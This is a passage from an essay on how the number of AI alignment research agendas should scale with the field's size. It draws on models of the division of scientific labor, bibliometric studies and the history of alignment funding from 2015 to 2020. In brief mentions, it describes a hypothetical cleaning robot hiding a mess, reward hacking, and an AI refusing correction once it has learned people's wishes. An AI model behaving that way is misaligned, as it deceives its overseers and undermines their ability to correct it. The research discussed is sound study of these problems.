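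The example also starts every agenda at once. Scherer summarizes earlier work in which he looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95 percent chance of success over six periods, using projects that each have a 5 percent chance. The cheapest schedule was to start 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, stopping at the first success. That adds up to 60, the same number of agendas as in the first row, but a field that can wait may never need most of them.

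### When agendas fail together

So far the agendas have succeeded or failed independently. Suppose instead that they all depend on one assumption, such as that developers will keep building AI systems much like today's, and that this assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true. Every agenda fails if the assumption is false, and each team of 10 has a 10 percent chance of success if it is true, so each team's overall chance is still 5 percent. But the chance that at least one of 60 agendas succeeds is now only 50 percent, compared with 95 percent when they were independent.

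The shared assumption also removes most of the reason to have so many agendas. With 600 people, 15 teams of 40 would have a 48 percent chance of success, almost as good as 60 teams of 10. If the agendas were independent, going from 15 to 60 teams would raise the chance from 79 to 95 percent. Correlated failure is a much smaller problem for a small field. With 60 people, the shared assumption lowers the chance only from 27 to 24 percent.

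Adding agendas that depend on a different assumption helps. If 30 of the 60 agendas relied on another assumption, also with a 50 percent chance of being true, the field's chance of success would rise from 50 to 73 percent. Kidd asked for agendas with decorrelated failure modes to get this benefit.

Kitcher assumes the opposite case, in which two methods can't both succeed. The failure of one method then makes the other more likely to work, which strengthens the argument for having both. But this assumption can't hold for a long list of good agendas. If each agenda's chance of success has a ceiling of 10 percent, at most ten could all exclude one another, because their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent.

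### Searching without a map

In all of these calculations, someone knows how promising each approach is. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to learn this as they work. Each square of a 101-by-101 grid represents one way of studying a topic, with similar ways next to each other. The height of a square represents how significant its results would be. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start on worthless squares and learn about others only by visiting them or by seeing where colleagues have been.

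In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, two kinds of scientist pay attention to their colleagues. Followers move toward the best nearby square that someone has already visited, while mavericks prefer squares that nobody has tried. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in 12 percent of runs. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable squares explored from 17 percent to 28 percent.

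Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks lead followers to explore more. They also assumed that being a maverick takes more resources, since followers can borrow techniques and equipment, and so they favored a community of many followers and a few mavericks. If this is right, it would support a β below 1 in alignment, because a few people starting new agendas could keep many more joiners productive.

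Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, checked the code and found that much of the result came from programming errors. The program let followers move to squares that were merely as good as their own, instead of only to better ones, so isolated followers spent the whole simulation stepping back and forth between two worthless squares. The baseline was a third group, the controls, who ignored their colleagues. The program made them stand still 98 percent of the time on worthless squares.

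With these errors corrected, 10 controls found both summits in every run, while 10 mavericks did so in 75 percent of runs. After 200 rounds, 100 controls had explored 67 percent of the valuable squares, compared with 37 percent for mavericks and 23 percent for followers. Adding mavericks to a community of followers still increased the total explored, but the followers themselves explored no more than before.

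This undermines the case for mixing two types of researcher, which Alexander and colleagues distinguish from the case for spreading researchers over many approaches. One of their simulations supports spreading out. In it, everyone followed the same rule and turned away from colleagues who came too close. A community of 100 explored 86 percent of the valuable squares in 200 rounds. For alignment, this suggests that the field doesn't need a special class of founders, as long as ordinary researchers avoid crowding into the same agendas.

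Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's model actually implies that everyone should be an explorer, and attributes this to implausible modeling choices. In Thoma's alternative model, having both explorers and people who develop existing work helps, but only if scientists are flexible enough to change topics and know enough about work unlike their own. The benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed. If alignment researchers can't easily move from mathematics to experiments, or never read outside one agenda, the field would gain less from having both kinds of people.

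Alexander and colleagues also tested landscapes where the value of one part of an approach depends on the other parts. Copying a colleague's successful change barely affected how well the scientists ended up doing when similar approaches had unrelated values, but it cut the search time by about half or more when similar approaches had similar values. They doubt that anyone can know which kind of landscape a real science has.

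### When everyone hears the news

Even a field that starts with several approaches can abandon the best one too early. In a model the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates. In each round, every scientist uses the method they currently think is better, and so collects no data on the other. They then update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

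Zollman compared a group in which every scientist hears from everyone else with a ring in which each hears only from two neighbors. The ring was more likely to settle on the better method. If early results happen to make that method look worse, a fully connected group can abandon it all at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the ring, some scientists don't hear about those results and keep using the method. Stubborn scientists can also keep using a method despite poor early results, but if a group is both stubborn and poorly connected, its members may still disagree after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore recommends transient diversity, in which scientists use different methods long enough to test them and then converge on one.

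This could be a reason to keep alignment agendas somewhat separate, but the evidence is limited. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that less communication helps only under restricted conditions. In Zollman's comparison of these groups, the two methods succeeded 50 and 49.9 percent of the time, so early results could easily favor the worse one, and choosing it lowered the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The benefit might not extend to agendas that differ greatly in how well they work.

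Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients. According to the usual account, his report persuaded researchers to stop looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers, which delayed the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori* by decades. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They suspect that other historical examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

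### What the models take for granted

These models need more information than a preparadigmatic field has. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether a method's answer is correct. Chemists can check a proposed structure against their data, but alignment researchers often want to know whether a method will work on systems that don't exist yet. They also disagree about what would count as success. An agenda could therefore appear to succeed without solving the problem, which would make the count of successes in the worked example too high.

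The models also start with a given list of approaches. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, a 1987 article by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, argues that many of the strategies for solving scientific problems are publicly known. In alignment, a new agenda often begins when someone formulates the problem differently, so the list may grow as people join. If newcomers bring ideas as good as the existing ones, quality falls more slowly down the list and β should be higher. If they mostly bring variations on existing agendas, the list barely grows. The models also treat researchers as interchangeable, although a new agenda needs a research lead, not just any 10 people.

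The most serious gap in Kitcher's model is that it assumes the chances of success are known, when nobody knows them. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealization of the rough judgments scientists already make about whether a method has too many people or too few. But the model's results may depend on it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg's summary of his research, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions of Kitcher's model and a related model changes how the models behave.

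Experts can misjudge which approach is best even when the physics is well understood. Scherer describes how the US government backed five methods of producing material for the atomic bomb. The methods' perceived prospects changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the favorites in December 1941, but the government cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

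Funders who disagree about how quickly promise declines can reach very different conclusions about how many alignment agendas to fund. If each agenda is 0.9 times as promising as the one before, the best number for 600 people is 25, but at 0.5 times it is only 12. A funder who can't rank the agendas has to treat them as equally promising, as in the first row of the table, where β is 1 until the candidates run out. That funder would open many agendas that a better-informed one would reject, and the average agenda would be worse. Nelson's solution was to pay for a cheap trial of each before committing more money, but that only helps if the funder can tell good agendas from bad ones by their trials.

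## What happened to variety in other growing sciences

Physics, medicine and many other sciences have grown by much larger factors than alignment has, so their publication records offer some evidence on whether variety keeps up with growth. The studies closest to this question count things that databases record, such as phrases in titles, subject headings and institutions, rather than research agendas. Their results depend a good deal on what they count.

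### Phrases, headings and institutions

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, treated each phrase in an article's title, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", as one concept. The data cover about 440,000 articles in physics, 160,000 in astronomy and 19.6 million in biomedicine, spanning 67 to 125 years. For each period, Milojević counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000 title phrases, each drawn from roughly 3,000 articles. While the number of articles published per year rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, the number of different phrases in a sample rose only "within a factor of few".

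If that factor is three, the exponent is between 0.16 and 0.24. This isn't an estimate of β, though, because every sample is the same size. If a field's mix of common and rare topics never changed, every sample would contain about the same number of different phrases, so the exponent would be zero. But as the field published more papers, more of the rare topics would appear, and the total number of different phrases would keep rising. Milojević's result means that 3,000 papers picked at random now differ from one another more than they once did, but it doesn't measure how fast the total number of topics grew.

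Publishing more papers doesn't reliably bring more variety. In physics, variety grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of articles was flat. In biomedicine, it grew fastest in the 1960s, and Milojević links that growth to a large increase in funding and an influx of researchers from other fields. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) also reports slow growth in variety in computational linguistics, a field much closer to alignment.

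Estimating an exponent like β requires total counts. In about 100,000 papers on human papillomavirus, RNA interference and magnetic resonance imaging, *A Triple Helix Model of Medical Innovation* found that the number of different subject headings grew as the total use of headings to the power of about 0.7. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that the number of different papers cited grew as the total number of citations to a power between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the discipline. The exponent was lower in disciplines that grew faster. Both studies measure the volume of literature instead of the number of people, but the two grow almost proportionally. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that the number of physics papers rises as the number of authors to the power 1.04.

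In *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions*, Burghardt, He and colleagues (2020) used almost ten million papers to measure how the number of institutions grew with the number of researchers. It grew as the number of researchers to the power 0.50 in physics, 0.55 in mathematics and computer science, and 0.62 in sociology.

| Measure of variety | Measure of size | Exponent | Increase in variety if size grows tenfold |
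|---|---|---|---|
| Medical subject headings | Total uses of headings | about 0.7 | about 5 times |
| Different papers cited | Citations | 0.73–0.81 | 5.4–6.5 times |
| Research institutions | Researchers | 0.50–0.62 | 3.2–4.2 times |

In all three rows, variety grew more slowly than the field. It is less clear how well this applies to agendas. Subject headings are much narrower than agendas, and a new agenda may combine existing headings without adding any. The headings also come from an official list, which may hold the exponent down, as it did when Bettencourt and colleagues counted occupations. Institutions, like alignment organizations, can take up new agendas without growing in number. That may be why the exponents for institutions are the lowest in the table and lie toward the bottom of the 0.4 to 1.2 range for alignment organizations.

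### Attention in large fields

A new idea adds little useful variety if other researchers never take it up. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) predicts that this happens more often as fields grow. Readers with too many papers to read make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete for readers, and if they arrive too quickly, none may spread through the whole field.

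Chu and Evans tested the prediction on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, from 1960 to 2014. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Its correlation with the next year's ranking was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

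Large fields also tend to be old, and researchers in an old field may have settled on its central papers for good reasons. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans separated the effects of size and age as far as they could. With subject and year held constant, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. The figures of 0.25 and 0.74 imply a rise of almost 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so age and differences between subjects probably explain more than half of the pattern. Size still seems to matter, and not only because newcomers read differently, since the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite one of the field's leading papers when the field was ten times larger.

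A field can keep progressing while its list of leading papers stays the same. Chu and Evans point out that molecular biology has had the same most-cited paper since 1982 and would be hard to call stagnant. That paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, which biologists can use in many lines of research. Still, Chu and Evans's results suggest that the number of alignment agendas could rise without much change in the number that most researchers follow.

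### Small teams and large teams

Even if the number of agendas grows, people can divide the work within each one in different ways. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint of an influential 2019 article in *Nature*, compared the work of teams of different sizes using more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. Their measure, the disruption index, is based on what later papers cite. If later papers cite a study but ignore the study's own references, it has probably replaced earlier work. If they cite the references too, it has probably developed that work. The index is

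D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the study, B is the number that cite both the study and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. D runs from −1 for purely developing work to 1 for purely disruptive work.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as team size increased. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same author and controlled for subject matter. The pattern held in 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, which are close to much alignment research. Researchers in those fields mostly publish in conference proceedings,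 which the data left out.

Critics have focused on the index itself. Later authors are more likely to cite something on a long reference list, which raises B and R and pushes D down or toward zero. Larger teams cite more references, so their papers can look less disruptive for this reason alone. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) allowed for the growth of citations in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they describe as noise.

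Lin, Li and Wu replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) that this analysis counted citations for only five years after publication. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year limit, but found that it turned negative again at ten years or more, because small teams' papers take longer to gain attention.

To test how much such choices matter, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of the statistical model on the same data. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. They then kept only the 60 versions they considered well justified, all of which compared each author's papers with one another. Smaller teams were more disruptive in 58 of these, but the effect was very small. A team of two scored about 5 percent of a standard deviation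 higher on disruption than a team of seven, while the gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30 percent of a standard deviation.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), the newest analysis, reverses the original finding. Huang and Xie examined 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, even when they counted citations over 30 years, so the reply by Lin and colleagues doesn't answer this objection. Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which applies the disruption formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. It separated Nobel Prize papers and other recognized breakthroughs from ordinary papers far better than the old index. The new measure also rose with team size,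 from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

The new measure has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on a paper's citation count. Suppose one paper has 1,000 citations and another has 10. In both cases, a tenth of the citing papers also cite a certain reference, and another 100 papers cite the reference but not the paper. The first paper scores (900 − 100)/1,100, or 0.73, and the second scores (9 − 1)/110, or 0.07, only because the first has more citations. Prize-winning papers tend to have many citations, and Wu and colleagues found that papers by larger teams receive somewhat more. Some of large teams' apparent advantage may therefore come from having more citations. Huang and Xie also compare papers by different people and don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

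Other evidence for small teams doesn't use the index. Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, looked for the first appearance of each scientific concept in the titles of 88 million papers. Teams of two were the most likely to introduce one, and the chance fell as teams grew, but the correlation with team size was only −0.002. Milojević found larger differences. In physics and astronomy, a sample of papers by teams of about 60 contained 60 percent as many different phrases as a sample by single authors or small teams. Replacing some single-author physics papers with papers by large teams lowered the variety of the sample, which suggests that the large teams were not covering topics of their own. In biomedicine, where most work needs a laboratory, teams of three to five covered the widest range of topics.

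The case that small teams are more disruptive is weak, but the case that their papers cover more topics is somewhat better. Both claims concern the number of authors on a paper, not the number of people on an agenda. An agenda with 100 people can publish through 20 teams of five, so an advantage for small teams would support small projects whether β was 0 or 1.

### Money and effort per result

Funders face a related choice between giving a few researchers large grants and giving many researchers small ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They fitted I = aF^b, where I is a researcher's scientific impact and F is the size of the grant. If b is below 1, impact grows more slowly than funding. At b = 0.75, for example, splitting a grant equally between two similar researchers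 would produce 19 percent more total impact than giving it all to one.

For the number of highly cited papers, b was between 0.22 and 0.43, and two small grants produced 20 percent more of these papers than one grant of twice the size. For total citations, b was 0.73, 0.76 and 1.14 in the three disciplines, and none differed significantly from 1. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore good for highly cited papers but inconclusive for total citations. Researchers whose grants increased did not, on average, have more impact afterward.

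*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reviews the arguments for concentrating money. A small share of scientists produce much of the most influential work, past performance predicts later performance, and some research needs shared facilities that small grants can't buy. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers with high impact in one period tended to have high impact in the next. This helps a funder choose people, but it doesn't mean that giving them more money will increase their impact proportionally.

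Very small groups may not work well either. According to *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, studies of research groups generally find a critical mass of about 5 to 8 people and no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. The critical mass resembles the start-up cost in the previous section's worked example. More than half of the alignment organizations in McAleese's table have five people or fewer, so some may be below the critical mass unless they work closely with others.

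Funding small teams may not preserve what makes them different from large ones. Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, and found that small teams with this support developed existing ideas as much as large teams did. They suggest that cautious reviewers and the need to deliver what a proposal promised may be among the causes.

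A science may also need more people for each result as it grows. In a 2009 article on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones argued that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and respond by training longer, specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that the regular doubling of computer chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Pandora's Box* (2023) summarizes a study of 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents that found a relative decline in innovation, and mentions the burden of knowledge as one explanation. That study uses the disruption index, so the objection about long reference lists applies to it too.

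If the burden of knowledge is the cause, β should be somewhat below 1. If the start-up cost in the worked example doubled while a field grew from 60 people to 600, the best team size would rise to about 15 and the best number of agendas from 6 to 40, so β would be 0.82. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers may instead be stuck in overworked areas, which would be a reason to open more agendas. We can't tell from rising effort per result which explanation is right. The burden is probably lighter in alignment than in physics because most of the alignment literature is recent, although newcomers to experimental agendas also have to learn machine learning.

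### How far this applies to alignment

Alignment is much smaller than the fields where Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. The 2025 Shallow Review has about 800 links, which makes alignment comparable to a field with 1,000 papers a year, where the leading papers still changed quickly. But many alignment researchers also follow machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. If alignment researchers mostly read what people in that larger field consider important, unfamiliar alignment agendas may get little attention long before alignment is a large field.

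Alignment is also young. Chu and Evans acknowledge that small new fields may explore several directions before settling on central works, so an exponent taken from mature fields may be too low for alignment today. The medical data reduce this concern somewhat, since the papers on RNA interference begin in 1998, the year of a discovery that later won a Nobel Prize, and still fit an exponent of about 0.7. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) found that research on carbon nanotubes followed the same scaling as the larger field of nanotechnology. But that scaling describes how separate groups of collaborators join into one network, so it doesn't show that variety grows in the same way in small and large fields.

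A mature science also has time to wait for neglected ideas to gain recognition. Lin and colleagues argue that other researchers often take a decade or more to recognize small teams' most important work. If alignment researchers have less time than that, they would lose much of the benefit of unusual agendas unless others tested those agendas early. Citations are a poor substitute for such tests, because a method can influence hundreds of papers and still fail.

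Exponents from other sciences, like a measured β, only describe what happened. Burghardt and colleagues reproduced the growth of institutions with a simple random model. Newcomers usually join institutions that are already large but occasionally join a new one, and each new institution makes others possible. The model gives an exponent of 0.5 even though nobody in it considers how many institutions would be best for science.

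Researchers' choices can also leave promising topics unexplored. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect highly promising human genes they could study with existing technology. Possible causes include junior researchers' career prospects, the availability of grants and materials, and how much others already know about a gene. Where such pressures are strong, variety grows more slowly than it should, so a field that aimed for the observed exponent would also neglect good topics.

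## A few dozen researchers, 2015 to 2020

Estimates of how many people worked on alignment in 2015 range from about 30 to 50. An agenda often had only one person or one small institute working on it, so a single resignation could end it.

### Four starting points

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had the oldest agenda. It spent its early years publicizing the dangers of advanced AI, turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and published its agent foundations agenda in 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes the three questions behind the agenda: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

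One problem on this agenda was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a method called logical induction. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that such results are valuable because they make researchers less confused about what they are trying to build, though they don't tell anyone how to build a safe AI. MIRI expected an advanced AI built on principles like those in use at the time to be too opaque to align in practice.

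Paul Christiano wanted methods that would work with whatever kind of machine learning turned out to be most capable. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes his 2015 proposal for a system that does what a human operator would have done if the operator had been there to decide. A person would not have to approve every decision, and the system would avoid the danger of an AI pursuing a goal without oversight. But the system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator would need some way to oversee work too complex for an unaided person to follow. Christiano later addressed the oversight problem with iterated amplification, in which a person uses AI assistants to help train a more capable system, then uses copies of that system as the next set of assistants.

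*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is a list of problems rather than a research program. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. The other problems are how to supervise a system when checking every action is impractical, how to let it explore safely, and how to make it behave well in unfamiliar surroundings. A machine learning researcher could work on any of these without a view on superintelligent AI.

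Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its researchers wanted an AI to learn people's goals from their behavior instead of being given a fixed one. In what they call an assistance game, the AI tries to serve a person's goals but is unsure what they are, so it treats the person's objections as evidence about those goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a household robot that is about to take the children to the park. It sees their mother barricade the door and concludes that she doesn't want them to go.

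These groups had little use for one another's results because they disagreed about what needed solving. If MIRI was right about opacity, fixing the faults of current systems would not lead to a safe superintelligence. Researchers might not need a complete theory of rational agents if Christiano was right. MIRI doubted that anyone knew how to build CHAI's assistance games, and worried that an AI would have no reason to accept correction once it had learned all it could about people's wishes. At the time of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI were still too imprecise to resolve.

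### Many small grants and a few large ones

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. A center for AI strategy under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was to get $1.5 million, and four conferences and education programs about $450,000 in total. Using the $7 million figure, this left around $5 million for the other 32 projects, or roughly $160,000 each. Several of these concerned law, employment or autonomous weapons rather than alignment.

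Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 of the money, thought it was too early to know which directions would matter and hoped the round would widen the range of approaches. But FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and the average project got about $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student. That could help a professor who already had a laboratory, but it couldn't pay for a new team of 5 to 8 people, the critical mass according to studies of research groups. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets had led some strong applicants to withdraw. This may be partly why the round had few projects on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which is now the basis of the leading AI systems.

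Open Philanthropy's own grants over the next two years went to a few institutions.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |

CHAI's grant was worth $1.1 million a year, as much as 18 average FLI projects. Open Philanthropy explained in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that a center would give interested researchers somewhere to learn about the subject and would make it more respectable within computer science. The OpenAI grant, which Naik discussed in *Open Philanthropy Project* on March 31, 2017, was over 70 percent of the total in the table. It is a poor measure of spending on alignment, since OpenAI was also trying to build more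 capable AI and the grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. One of its program officers spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agent foundations agenda, and technical advisors and outside academics reviewed five recent results. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce these results in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because it valued having an unusual approach in the field. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

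About a year later, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $1.25 million a year (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017), close to the amount it had earlier rejected. MIRI had by then published logical induction, so Open Philanthropy had more evidence, but the reversal still suggests that its original judgment was an unreliable basis for deciding how large the agenda should be.

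Very few people could make such judgments. Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt were the four technical advisors in the MIRI review, and all four had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei sat on FLI's review panel, and Christiano and Steinhardt received FLI grants. The agendas were based on different ideas, but their funding depended on overlapping groups of people, so one advisor's mistake could affect several agendas.

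### What became of the 2015 projects

Open Philanthropy reviewed the FLI round after a year and a half. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the round. Another eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round.

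The reviewers had little confidence in these ratings because they had not studied the projects in depth. They had also become more worried about applicants who describe their existing research as safety research to get a grant. Counting all 37 projects as new alignment agendas would therefore greatly exaggerate the field's variety. FLI had held back $4 million for the areas that proved most promising, much as Nelson recommended cheap trials before large commitments. But even after 18 months, the results of such a trial were hard to judge.

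Russell, who had about $340,000 from FLI, got the money for CHAI the next year. Good Ventures renewed that funding in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five more years (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). Christiano took his research to OpenAI and also became a small funder. *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) describes his plan to give independent researchers about $120,000 at $10,000 a month, enough to employ one person for a year.

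AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received a grant of $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected this and a smaller grant to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy began supporting the project that December and later renewed its support with $100,000 over two years. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, received more money under Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). MIRI's Benja Fallenstein had a grant to study, among other things, AI systems that don't resist correction. Around the same time, Fallenstein began the forerunner of a much larger MIRI program, which ended in 2020.

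FLI's small grants helped the researchers behind these five projects begin or extend their work, and larger grants from Open Philanthropy, which in Christiano's case came through OpenAI, helped them continue. The five are not a fair sample, because these researchers already were or later became well known in the field.

### MIRI as a single point of failure

In May 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Jessica Taylor led it, and MIRI planned to split its research time between this and agent foundations. By July 2017, MIRI had gained four full-time researchers but lost Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who had both worked on the new agenda (MIRI 2017). MIRI cancelled the agenda despite the net gain of two researchers. According to *Agent foundations* on Issa Rice's wiki, it did so when Taylor and LaVictoire left. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) puts more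 weight on the problems having proved less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research. Both explanations could be true, since how tractable a problem looks depends on who is there to work on it.

Senior staff had meanwhile begun another program, hoping to find a new basis for AI that would be transparent from the outset, as an alternative to training neural networks. From 2018 MIRI kept most of its results private by default. It feared that some insights would help others build more powerful AI, and its researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to attract and assess recruits, reduce feedback from outsiders, and deprive other researchers of useful results.

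In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

Critics later complained that MIRI had been a single point of failure for the field. For years it was the default place to apply or donate, but it turned away people who weren't good enough, and they had few other places to improve. Until the new program began, it also wanted recruits whose taste in research closely matched its own. Because MIRI was secretive, outsiders couldn't find out in detail what it had tried or why it had failed. Another group might repeat the same mistake, or avoid a promising idea because it assumed MIRI had already tested it. A failed agenda can still be useful if others can learn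 what happened and choose better as a result.

The complaint is strongest for the early years. By 2017 donors had other options, and *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* covers six main organizations. Even so, only MIRI, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute did much technical alignment research, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute was also a MIRI research associate. MIRI continued to publish part of its agent foundations work, including two new mathematical frameworks in 2020, but outsiders could not learn from the program that had been its largest focus.

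The critics also wanted more approaches that were unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Others replied that similar agendas can be a sign of good judgment. The researcher John Wentworth has described how he, Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant came from very different directions to nearly the same problem, that of how people form the concepts they use to understand the world. If several able people independently decide that the same question is the most important, telling some of them to work on something else for variety could waste their time.

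Garrabrant and Christiano's agreement is some evidence that the question matters, but less than it would be from two people who had never met. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and in 2017 MIRI ran a workshop on his agenda, so the two had some opportunity to influence each other. The case for convergence is also about which question to work on, and researchers who agree on that can still try several methods of answering it.

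After the failure, MIRI considered housing a more diverse set of projects that would exchange some ideas. Instead, it reduced its alignment research, and in 2024 it was expanding its work on communications and the technical side of AI governance (MIRI, 2024).

### How many agendas the field could lead

The agendas that lasted did so in different ways. Christiano's depended heavily on him, but he took it with him when he changed employer. CHAI had a university, a five-year grant and several senior professors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described problems that remained in use without needing anyone to lead the work, and one of them, reward hacking, is still a central concern. Agent foundations had several people able to set its direction. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, wrote a paper that got very mixed reviews in Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment, but Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda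 was still going in 2025.

With about ten people per agenda, as in the earlier worked example, a field of 30 to 50 people would have three to five agendas, roughly as many as alignment had. This makes the small number of agendas less surprising, but it doesn't show that the division was right.

Money was a constraint in 2015. Open Philanthropy believed FLI would have had to reject promising proposals without its contribution, although Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led it to expect. By 2017 money was a much smaller obstacle, at least for MIRI, which raised $5.8 million that year and spent just under $2.1 million. Since 2015, MIRI had wanted to explore several research programs once it could support a larger team (MIRI, 2017). It then set a goal of hiring ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. About halfway through that period, its research staff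 had grown by two.

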